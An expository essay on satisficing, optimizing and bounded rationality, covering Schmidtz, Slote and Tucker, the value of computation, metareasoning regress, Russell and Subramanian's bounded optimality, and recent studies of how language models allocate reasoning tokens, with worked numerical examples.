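Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, agreed that satisficing is often rational, but only when it serves a further purpose. He treated satisficing and optimizing as two rules for when to stop searching. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first adequate meal, while an optimizer looks at everything on the counter, or as much as time allows, and then takes the best. A subtler optimizer also counts the cost of looking, and stops when

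P × U − C < 0

P is the probability that further search will turn up a better option, U is the utility of finding one, and C is the cost of the search. Comparing P × U − C with zero makes sense only if U is the gain over the best option found so far, not the total value of the new one. Suppose another day of flat-hunting has a 20% chance of turning up a flat worth 15 units more than the best so far, and the day costs 4 units. The search is worth 0.2 × 15 − 4 = −1, so the optimizer stops. If the chance were 40%, the search would be worth 2 units and she would continue.

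A satisficer might take the same flat, but he would need to know only that it met his standard, and he would still take it if the chance of finding something better were 40%. Schmidtz therefore denied that satisficing is this calculation in disguise. Even when the two rules lead to the same choice, their reasons differ and they require different information. Calling the satisficer a secret optimizer would credit him with calculations that he did not make and often could not have made. A person would also have to search for the best moment to stop. For a tube of toothpaste that search is not worth the trouble, and deciding how long to spend on it would begin a regress.

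To explain when satisficing is rational, Schmidtz distinguished local goals, which concern one part of a life, from the global goal of making one's life as a whole go well. A man may want better clothes so that he looks better, gets promoted and advances his career. If he insisted on the best wardrobe, he might have no time left for the career. Someone who wants the best life overall will therefore settle for "good enough" in many parts of it.

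House-hunters can limit their search with a deadline, which limits how long they look, or with an aspiration level, which sets how good a house must be for them to accept it. With only a one-month deadline, a buyer who saw a good house on the second day would keep looking for four more weeks. With an aspiration level, the buyer could spend those weeks on other things. Schmidtz suspected that aspiration levels work best for people who know exactly what they want, and that others do better to set a deadline and take the house they like most. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted and resolved to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85% of them, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote.

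On this view satisficing has only instrumental value. A satisficer gives up the chance of something preferable, and Schmidtz held that there must be a reason for giving it up, which is often easy to supply. *We Are Optimizers* discusses an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was content to stay on the Italian Riviera although she would have been happier in Rome. Suppose she has seven days left, each worth 10 units on the Riviera or 12 in Rome, and the journey takes a day and 2 units of hassle. Going to Rome is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying. If the hassle were only 1 unit, she would be giving up something slightly better. Intuitions about holidays are hardly precise enough to separate these cases, so the fact that staying seems reasonable does little to support Slote.

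### The charge of choosing the worse option for no reason

According to Slote, Philip Pettit objected that people who reject a better option for one that is good enough have a reason to choose that option, but no reason to choose it over the better one. Schmidtz illustrated the point with a seller who receives two offers at once, for $200,000 and $210,000, and finds both satisfactory. She cannot justify taking the lower offer on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because the higher one is too. Whatever makes the higher offer better is also a reason to accept it.

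Michael Byron, in the *Introduction* to a 2004 collection of papers on satisficing, set out a similar puzzle about preference. He has a bottle each of Zinfandel and Shiraz, and he currently prefers the Zinfandel. If that preference already takes account of all his reasons, it is hard to see how choosing the Shiraz could be rational because it is satisfactory. Byron had argued in 1998 that satisficing of this kind is incoherent, because the agent has an end and knowingly chooses a worse means to it.

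Slote gave Pettit two answers. The first was that people do not always need a reason to prefer what they choose. He recalled reading that Arthur Balfour, later the British prime minister, once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to choose one of two staircases up to a party. Balfour could sensibly have taken either, but only because neither was worse, so the story does not show that someone can sensibly choose a worse option without a reason. Slote's second answer was that moderate people do have a reason to turn down great wealth, which is that it is far more than they need. This reason will not move an optimizer, but another person's suffering does not move an egoist either, and nobody concludes that suffering gives no reason to help.

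A related objection is that the moderate person is weak-willed, like a smoker who lights up despite believing it would be better not to. Slote replied that this confuses outcomes with actions. The hero believes that great wealth would leave him better off, but he need not believe that asking for it would be the better thing to do. He can therefore ask for less without acting against his own judgement.

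Slote did not defend every choice of the worse option. If a seller has firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000, he wrote, even a moderate person could take the higher one. Holding out for more money can be "grubbing", but accepting money already on offer is not, and the seller might one day need the extra $10,000. This suggests that an option's being good enough does not by itself justify refusing a better one, and that Slote's case for settling for less depends on the person not needing more.

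Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If people may always take whatever is good enough, a seller may accept the lower of two simultaneous offers, which seems plainly irrational. If they may do so only in special circumstances, such as when waiting for another offer would cause anxiety, a maximizer can count those circumstances as disadvantages of holding out for more. Lack of need is harder to count this way. A maximizer can include it in a calculation of everything the hero prefers, but not in a calculation of his well-being, since he admits that more money would make him better off.

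Chris Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that the two sides have partly been arguing about different things. He describes two women who each turn down a better option. Mary wants as much good as she can get but has an opposing reason, for example that the better option would violate someone's rights. Suzy has no such reason and aims only at having enough, for its own sake. Tucker calls only Suzy's choice "satisficing". He thinks Slote's moderate person is more like Mary, because not needing more counts as a reason against taking it. Slote's argument could therefore succeed without showing that Suzy is rational.

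Tucker nevertheless defends Suzy against the objections. A reason can justify a choice, making it acceptable unless something counts against it, and can also require a choice, making any alternative unacceptable unless something counts in that alternative's favour. Pettit's charge depends on the assumption that the reason for taking a better option always requires people to take it. Tucker proposes that it does so only until a person is well off, after which the prospect of further improvement justifies taking the better option but does not require it.

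In Tucker's example, Suzy can choose a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or one with 9,000,001. The nine million units are an excellent reason to choose the first life, and hence to pass over the second. The extra unit would justify choosing the second life without making the first a mistake. Suzy's ultimate aim is to have at least nine million units, which either life achieves. Byron's charge of incoherence would apply if she instead wanted as much well-being as possible.

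Tucker's answer to Byron works, but it also makes Suzy look less like an exception to maximizing. A utility function that assigns 1 to every life with at least nine million units and 0 to every other life describes her aim exactly. It has the form of Simon's two-valued pay-off function, but it represents what she ultimately wants. Both lives score 1, so she maximizes whichever she chooses. The second life is better for her, but it doesn't satisfy her aim any better. Anyone who still calls her irrational must say that she ought to want more well-being, and expected-utility theory doesn't support that demand. Tucker claims only a stalemate. He shows that reasons could stop requiring a particular choice once a person is well off, but he does not argue that they do.

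### Choices with no best option

Sometimes no option is best, because each is worse than some other option. Schmidtz borrowed an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so fast that he would always do better to wait another day, but if he always waits, he never drinks it. Each day has a definite utility but none has the highest, so he cannot choose a day by maximizing expected utility, even with more computing power.

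How bad this is depends on how the wine improves. If its value on day n is 100 × (1 − 1/n), it is worth 90 on day 10 and 99 on day 100, and it never reaches 100. If he opens it on day 100, he gets more than 99% of the value he could have had by waiting any longer. But if its value on day n is n, the value has no upper limit, and the wine he drinks on day 1,000 is only a tenth as good as it would have been on day 10,000.

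Schmidtz suggested that he pick a date, such as New Year's Eve, and drink it then. He could justify choosing some date over waiting for ever, even though he could not justify choosing that date over the following day. According to Tucker, Roy Sorensen holds that any choice in such a situation is irrational, while many other philosophers find it obvious that one may choose some arbitrarily high value. Sorensen's position is hard to accept, because it implies that the drinker is irrational for not taking the best option even though there is no best option to take.

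The wine example shows that people can rationally take less than they could have had, but not that they can rationally decline a best option when there is one. It also weakens Slote's fairy tale, because a hero who may ask for any sum of money cannot ask for the largest, so he has to settle for less than he could get. A better test would be a fairy who offered only two gifts, a comfortable income or ten times as much. Slote would presumably still let the hero take the smaller gift, provided that he would never need more. But that choice would be much closer to a seller's choice between two firm offers, and less clearly rational.

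Tenenbaum gives a more everyday reason for satisficing, which is that people's goals are vague. Someone who sets out to bake a cake usually hasn't decided exactly how large to make it or how long to spend on it. A woman who wants to run a marathon may have no particular race or finishing time in mind, though she will fail if she puts it off for too long. Tenenbaum argues that people cannot maximize when they pursue such goals, so they need a rule of satisficing whose justification does not depend on its being a good way to maximize. Satisficing would then be rational in itself, without requiring anyone to turn down an option they know to be better.

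Schmidtz's instrumental view also has to allow for cases where no option is best. He imagined someone torn between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. If no common scale measures the two, there may be no best choice for his life as a whole. The person can still reject options that serve neither goal, and eventually he does better to choose between the goals than to go on hesitating. But then his choice can't be a means to the best possible life, because no life open to him is best.

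### Moderation and satisficing

Schmidtz also distinguished satisficing from moderation, which Slote had conflated. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, whereas satisficing concerns how they pursue it. Someone who will be satisfied with nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer but is not moderate. A man who wants only a small garden is moderate, but he is not satisficing if he inspects every plot in town to find the one that suits him best.

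By this distinction, the fairy-tale hero is moderate but need not be a satisficer. Schmidtz accepted that a person who values moderation can choose the smaller of two satisfactory options because it is more moderate, but he wanted an explanation of why moderation is rational, not just an intuition that it makes sense. In a later book, Slote described a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could be. Schmidtz pointed out that a modest ambition might leave her more time for her children and her health. Her mother's example might also give her a clearer idea of what to do, and so make her a better lawyer than she would become by aiming higher. Slote thought some people have limited ambitions that no such benefit explains.

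Slote also thought moderation more admirable than optimizing. In his view, people who try to get the most out of every situation lack spontaneity and seem needy and grasping to others. He meant this as a criticism of their character, and explicitly allowed that they could be perfectly rational.

For Schmidtz, then, satisficing is a choice of means. A house-hunter who could inspect every house in an instant would have little reason to satisfice, although she would still want the same things from a house. Slote's view concerns how far people must pursue their ends. They can care about their own well-being without being obliged to get as much of it as possible. But this view does not determine what they should care about. An ambitious man may be content with a modest promotion, and a vindictive one with humiliating a single rival. By Slote's standard, neither man is irrational for stopping there,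 and the vindictive man is not irrational for wanting revenge.

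## Counting the cost of thinking, and the regress it starts

The house-hunter in Schmidtz's formula stops looking once another day would cost more than it is likely to gain her. She is still a maximizer, but she counts the search among her costs. The statistician I. J. Good proposed treating time spent thinking the same way. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his 1971 definition of type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality, the classical ideal, leaves those costs out. By Good's standard, Savage's bettor is right to guess the digit of π.

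In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace the approach to 1968, when Good suggested using it to control search in chess programs. James Matheson independently took a method that economists use to price information, such as a geological survey, by how much it improves a decision, and applied it to calculation. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz developed similar ideas for computer programs that reason under time pressure. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with uncertain results, and used this to control search in an Othello program.

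### The value of a computation

Before computing anything, an agent would take the action that looks best on its current beliefs. A computation may change those beliefs, and the agent will then take whatever looks best afterwards. Russell and Wefald therefore defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final choice, minus the cost:

value of computation = E[highest expected utility after computing] − highest expected utility now − cost

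E stands for the average over the results that the computation might have.

Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B looks worth 8. A computation costing c would reveal that B is worth either 4 or 12, with equal probability. Without computing, the agent takes A and gets 10. If it computes, it still takes A when B is worth 4 but switches to B when B is worth 12. Before subtracting c, it gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 = 11 on average, so the computation has a net value of 1 − c, and the agent should run it if c is below 1. If B could only turn out to be worth 7 or 9, the agent would take A either way, and the computation would have a net value of −c.

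This calculation treats the result of a computation as unknown until the agent has run it. Type II rationality therefore supports the bettor's guess only by dropping the assumption of logical omniscience. It doesn't specify how an agent should assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't done.

An agent often has to decide how long to think as well as whether to think. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, discussed a doctor who must choose a treatment while delay harms the patient. The doctor's computer program can give an answer at any time, and gives a better one if it runs for longer. In one of their models, the answer after t seconds is worth 1 − e^(−kt), which rises quickly and then levels off towards 1, and each second of delay reduces the net value by c. The program should stop when the gain from running a moment longer equals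 the loss from delay, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. If c doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If c reaches 0.1, the program is not worth running at all.

How much an agent loses by thinking longer depends on what it wants and on its equipment. A minute's delay matters more to a doctor with a bleeding patient than to one planning a check-up, and a faster computer finishes the same calculation sooner. Accounting for this loss doesn't change the utilities of the outcomes, and a poisoner could use the same formula as the doctor. An agent would have to count thinking among its ends only if it enjoyed or disliked thinking for its own sake.

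### Looking one step ahead

An agent that considers only its next computation can make a mistake when changing its choice would take two. Suppose A is again worth 10, and B is worth 8 plus two unknown terms. Each term is equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5, and each takes one computation to learn. After one computation, B's expected value will be either 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so the first computation alone never changes the choice. Its one-step value is therefore −c, and the agent takes A without thinking.

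It would do better to learn one term, and then learn the other only if the first was favourable. Both terms are favourable in one case out of four. B is then worth 11, and the agent gains 1 by switching to it, so the average gain is ¼. The agent always does the first computation but does the second only half the time, so the average cost is 1.5c, and the plan is worthwhile if c is below 1/6. If c is 0.1, the average gain is 0.25 and the average cost is 0.15. Committing to both computations in advance would cost 0.2, so being able to stop after an unfavourable first term saves 0.05 on average.

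For this reason, *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards. Hay and colleagues proved that one-step reasoning sometimes stops computing too early, but never too late, compared with the optimal policy.

They also proved that the expected number of computations under an optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example, knowing both terms would be worth ¼, so with c at 0.1 the limit is 2.5 computations. The best plan uses 1.5 on average.

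This limits the average but not any single case. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the second option to learn which. One simulated success and one failure leave the agent exactly as uncertain as before, so if a simulation was worth running at the start, it is worth running again. Two simulations cancel out this way four times in nine, and a long run of such pairs is possible. An optimal agent can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, because the computation it has already used doesn't affect whether it should run the next simulation.

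Hay and colleagues tested an approximate version of the theory in Go on a small board. A leading program chose its moves by simulating thousands of games. To pick which moves to simulate, it used a rule designed for gamblers at slot machines, who lose money whenever they try a bad machine. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the rule explored weak-looking moves too little. A version that picked the first move of each simulation by an estimate of the value of information won up to 64% of its games against the original.

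### Choosing how to think also takes thought

Working out the value of a computation itself takes computation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with saving for retirement. A person must decide how much to save this year. She can work that out in several ways, so she must also choose a method, then a way of choosing a method, and so on. Each problem includes costs that the previous one left out, so there is no obvious place to stop. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises the same objection to metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. If evaluating a plan has a cost, then so does weighing that cost against the plan's benefits.

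The regress matters in practice because choosing the best way to think can be harder than the original problem. As Russell and Subramanian interpret Good, a type II rational chess program examines whichever positions lead it to the best move in the time allowed. Identifying those positions could take far longer than examining them. Good himself proposed a fairly simple chess method that was far from optimal. If his standard applies to one decision at a time, it is hard to see how it could justify a suboptimal method.

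Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, measured the difficulty more exactly. In their example, a newspaper company has a few hours before dawn to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much it would save by spending any amount of computing time on each. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. Deciding whether any division of the time reaches a given saving is NP-complete. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before, but many algorithms have a set-up phase in which nothing improves.

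The hardest of their problems is planning a series of tests. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can climb down a staircase or jump over a hole, but a wrong guess destroys it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since only a staircase would be indoors. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping a small object and listening, although neither result identifies the gap on its own. A robot that looked only one step ahead would therefore choose the wrong first test. Planning such tests is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

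Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern methods that always find the best way to think, and an agent can do well with one that usually finds a good way. But even metareasoning that is easy by the standards of complexity theory can take too much computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that for one broad class of planning problems, the time needed to decide optimally when to stop planning is at most a fixed power of the time needed to plan. But it calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", because the extra computation is too great to ignore and the agent must then decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning.

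One way to limit the regress is to do very little computation at the top level. In the example from Horvitz and Breese, the program finds its stopping time with a formula that takes 0.01 seconds to evaluate. Delay reduces value by 0.04 per second, so evaluating the formula loses 0.0004, compared with a net value of 0.23. Deliberating about whether to use the formula could therefore save almost nothing. The formula is this quick to evaluate only because someone has already measured how fast the program's answers improve. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress differently, by optimizing over whole programs rather than over the deliberation behind each decision.

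### A sensible rule and a poor choice

Thorstad pairs the regress with a second paradox, the problem of rational irrationality. Someone who needs a hotel for a conference takes the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to make a minor decision, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, and to take a barely satisfactory room at the top of her price range. If she compared the two rooms, she would probably change her mind. The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, a conclusion Thorstad looks for a way to avoid.

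Most theorists of bounded rationality respond with Simon's procedural rationality, on which the booking is rational because the deliberation behind it was. Some economists have extended this idea to the regress. Barton Lipman showed that the series of ever-larger decision problems eventually converges on one that includes all the agent's options at every level. The best option in that problem determines what is rational lower down. Philippe Mongin looked for an action that all sufficiently high levels of deliberation would lead to, but according to Thorstad he found one only for agents whose deliberation leads to the same action whatever the facts are. Thorstad also doubts that infinite series of problems have much to do with real people's situation.

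Thorstad's main objection is that this approach excuses too much. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5. Experiments suggest they sense the risk of error, since they answer such questions more slowly and less confidently than similar questions without a tempting wrong answer. Checking every quick answer would waste effort, so any sensible policy for when to check will let some mistakes through. If an answer is rational whenever the policy that produced it is rational, then "10 cents" is rational, which Thorstad finds implausible.

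Another approach lowers the standard, as Slote did, so that choosing an adequate room is rational because it is good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster applied this to the regress by suggesting that people can decide at some level to stop deliberating and act. Thorstad replies that people who learn of a better room tend to take back their choice rather than defend it as adequate. He also doesn't see how satisficing ends the regress, since a satisficer still has to set an aspiration level, an order of search and a rule for adjusting the aspiration level, and can deliberate about each.

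Thorstad himself proposes judging each level separately by a maximizing standard. A way of deciding is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility, counting the effort it takes. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility. The effort of deciding does not count here, because it makes neither room better. The hotel guest therefore decided rationally but booked irrationally. People face a separate problem, with its own solution, at each level where they have a real choice, which is probably only the first few. They may decide when to think harder mainly by noticing feelings of confidence or unease, without calculation.

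This removes the regress from the assessment of decisions. The guest may have searched for exactly the right length of time even if nobody calculated it. But the proposal is less useful to someone who wants advice, because finding the best way of deciding is still an optimization problem that she may be unable to solve.

Judging a choice separately from how it was made can be harsh. Thorstad imagines a mother, preoccupied with work and bills, who takes out a loan she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. She had divided her attention as well as she could. He thinks her family can still blame her, and infers that taking the loan was irrational. But one could also say she made a serious mistake for which nobody in her position should be blamed. Thorstad himself holds that how people decide usually deserves at least as much attention as what they choose.

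### How long a language model should reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) based a training method on the value of computation. They scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the log probability the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers retrained it on those that scored above average. They ran this cycle five times.

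| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Training on correctness only | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Training on value minus cost | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training on correctness only | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training on value minus cost | 63.5% | 146 |

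The new method reduced token use by 23% on the smaller model and 32% on the larger one, compared with training on correctness only. The gains in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The trained models do not have to calculate the value of each token as they write. The researchers did the metareasoning during training, so it adds no computation when the models answer.

Later methods more directly train the decision of when to stop. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) gives an answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if not, then subtracts a penalty for each token. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, another 2,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. The method learns to predict correctness separately from the penalty, so changing the penalty affects only the stopping rule.

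Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, compared the action a model would take partway through its reasoning with the one it would take at the end, and used the comparison to train a small program that decides when to stop the reasoning. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this saved 42% of reasoning tokens with about the same success. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to stop by itself once its answer will no longer change. The training examples come from completed reasoning, so a step that prepares for a later change of answer is not treated as wasted, whereas an agent that looked only one step ahead would treat it that way.

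Models are much worse at dividing a budget among several problems. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave leading models from mid-2026 sets of six problems and a shared budget of either 20% or 80% of what each model would normally use. They used each model's record on single problems to work out the best division of the same budget, a task much like the newspaper company's. With the best division, the models would have solved more problems than they did in 71 of 72 comparisons. For example, on the tighter budget and without tools, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 0.34 out of six abstract reasoning problems, compared with 1.94 under the best division.

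No model could be expected to match a plan made with hindsight. But on the looser budget without tools, giving each problem an equal share would also have beaten at least three of the six models. This comparison somewhat favors equal shares, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of several separate attempts succeeded within its share. In the runs with tools, models also missed problems that the best division of the budget would have let them solve. On the tighter budget, the main cause for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was that they had spent the budget on other problems, which accounted for 66% and 59% of these misses. On the looser budget, the main cause for GPT-5.5 was giving up after making some progress.

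Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven mostly smaller models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with the point values shown. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and spent less effort on later ones. In the longest exams, effort had a correlation of −0.48 with a question's position but only 0.11 with its point value. Telling the models to plan made them attempt more questions, but did not direct their effort to the more valuable ones.

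In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with a large separate budget. Some of this effort may have been rational, because, as *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out, an agent must judge the value of continuing before it knows the outcome. The models' neglect of point values is harder to justify, since they were given those values at the start.

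Making metareasoning an explicit part of a system can help. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that an agent designed to choose what work to do next beat direct control in every comparison at its main budgets, across four benchmarks and three leading models. Simple rules have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues required three models to look briefly at every problem before working further on any of them. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six and also helped the other two models. In abstract reasoning, it lowered the score of a weaker model, Hy-3, from 1.22 to 0.48. According to the researchers, a quick test of a program shows whether more work is likely to help, whereas a brief look at an abstract puzzle uses up the budget and reveals little.

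## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Training a language model to stop reasoning at the right point changes the program it runs on every question. Russell and Subramanian argued in 1995 that standards of rationality should apply to the program as a whole. They called an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better on average in the situations it is likely to face. Horvitz had used the term in 1987, but Russell and Subramanian defined it formally and described some programs that provably meet the definition.

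### Four standards for a machine that must act in time

Russell and Subramanian compared bounded optimality with three other properties that a designer might want a machine to have.

Perfect rationality requires an agent to meet the classical ideal at every instant. Choosing an action takes time, so perfectly rational agents can exist only in trivial environments.

A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, but it might take 10^50 times too long to move. Russell and Subramanian thought that AI researchers had mostly aimed at calculative rationality and hoped to speed up their programs afterwards. An essay in the online magazine Edge points out that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't much use if the decision takes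 more than a few seconds.

Metalevel rationality is Good's type II rationality applied to each decision separately. Its drawback is that finding the best computations can be harder than solving the original problem.

Bounded optimality is a property of programs. Designers control a machine's computations and actions only through its program, and the same program has to make many decisions. Suppose one chess program needs an hour per move to identify the ideal positions to examine, while another uses a crude rule to pick fairly good ones in a millisecond. The second program will win more often in a timed game. A designer can therefore justify a simple, imperfect method such as the one Good proposed for chess.

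Moral philosophers had made a similar change, from judging each act by its consequences (act utilitarianism) to judging general policies (rule utilitarianism). Russell and Subramanian also cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students. Dennett concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating, and they concluded the same about programs.

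In game theory, choosing programs instead of actions can change which behaviour is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Perfectly rational players who know how many rounds they will play betray each other in every round. In 1985, Abraham Neyman stated a theorem about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that limit grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, mostly cooperating can also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching to another machine within the limit.

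### Agents, machines and programs

The formal definition begins with the agent's behaviour. At each moment the agent receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors or inputs deliver, and performs an action, which may be to do nothing. The agent function f assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. It describes what the agent does and when, but not how the agent arrives at the action.

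The agent also has an architecture M, a machine with limited speed and memory, and L_M is the set of programs that M can run. At each tick of the clock, M runs the program for one step, updates its memory and produces an action. Often the action is to do nothing, because the program has not finished. A program l running on M thereby implements one agent function, written Agent(l, M). The functions that some program can implement on M make up the feasible set:

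Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l in L_M }

A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible for M only if a program on M gives the right output at the right time. The best move in any chess position is computable by searching to the end of the game. In a tournament, a program that does this will lose on time long before it finishes, so the agent function it implements is one that makes no move.

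To compare programs, one needs a utility function U, which scores the whole history of the environment. The designer is free to choose it. The value V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when M runs l in the environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is an average over the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality then differ only in what they maximize over, where "argmax" means the item with the highest value:

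f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Unlike Good's definition, neither formula includes a separate penalty for thinking. U measures only what happens in the world, and a slow program scores badly because the patient has got worse, or the clock has run out, by the time it acts.

In most environments the perfectly rational agent function, f_opt, is not feasible, so no machine can meet the classical standard. But a best program for the machine, l_opt, always exists if the set of programs it can run, L_M, is finite. A computer with eight megabytes of memory stores about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most about 2^67,000,000 programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian did not identify that program, and studied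 much simpler agents instead.

### Choosing a program under time pressure

These simpler agents run a fixed list of decision rules. Each rule takes a known time and recommends an action of known average quality. When time is up, the agent takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished, then faces a new, unrelated problem.

Russell and Subramanian proved what the best list of rules is in three situations. If the agent has a known deadline, it should run only the highest-quality rule that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c, it should run only the rule with the highest value of q − ct, where q is the rule's quality and t its running time. If the deadline is uncertain and a signal marks its arrival, the best program may contain several rules. A quick rule at the start gives the agent something to act on if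 the deadline comes early.

Their example has three rules. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and gives one of quality 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and gives one of quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. To score a program, one multiplies the quality of the best answer available during each interval by the probability that the deadline falls in that interval, then adds the results.

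| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 2, 7 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2, 9 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Medium, slow | 5, 12 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian give the quick rule followed by the medium one as a bounded-optimal program, but the medium rule alone does equally well. Running the quick rule first gains 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds (probability 0.3). It also delays the medium rule by 2 seconds, which loses 0.3 if the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds (probability 0.2). The expected gain and expected loss are both 0.06. If the quick rule had a quality of 0.25, running it first would raise the score to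 0.275.

Always running the most accurate rule scores only 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish in time. An agent that learned each deadline in advance could always pick the best rule for it and score 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37. The agent in the example doesn't know the deadlines in advance, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that the program is badly designed.

If each second used instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the slow rule is best whenever that amount is less than 0.1 units of quality. All three rules yield exactly 0.1 units per second, so if the deduction is larger, none of them is worth running.

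### A simulated mail sorter

With more rules, the best list is harder to find by hand. Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal list always runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so the designer only has to choose which rules to include. Forty rules still allow about a trillion combinations. Their method builds up the best list step by step, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to the rules' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of rules. For forty rules that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, it takes about 1.3 million steps.

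They tried this on a simulated machine that reads zip codes and sends letters to bins. The machine must read each letter before the next one arrives, which happens at a random time. If it has no reading by then, it sends the letter to a reject bin. The simulation was modeled on a real system that used a single neural network on a chip.

The simulation had 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for t seconds read a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of zip codes correctly, or 59% after one second and 99% after five. Russell and Subramanian compared four kinds of program: the optimal sequence of networks, the best single network, the network whose running time equalled the average gap between letters, and the network that would finish before the next letter arrived 90% of the time. They scored each program by a combination of accuracy, speed and how few letters it rejected.

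Both the optimal sequence and the best single network scored highest at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, much of its advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, since a short network had usually produced some reading before a longer one finished. The network chosen to finish 90% of the time did badly when letters came quickly, and the one that matched the average gap fell far behind when they came slowly. In a further test, the average gap stayed at 20 seconds while the regularity of the gaps varied. The sequence did about equally well throughout, and its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became less regular.

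The 7% figure depends on the accuracy curve, which Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured. Having answers of increasing quality ready should help more generally, because the gain requires only that deadlines vary and that better answers take longer.

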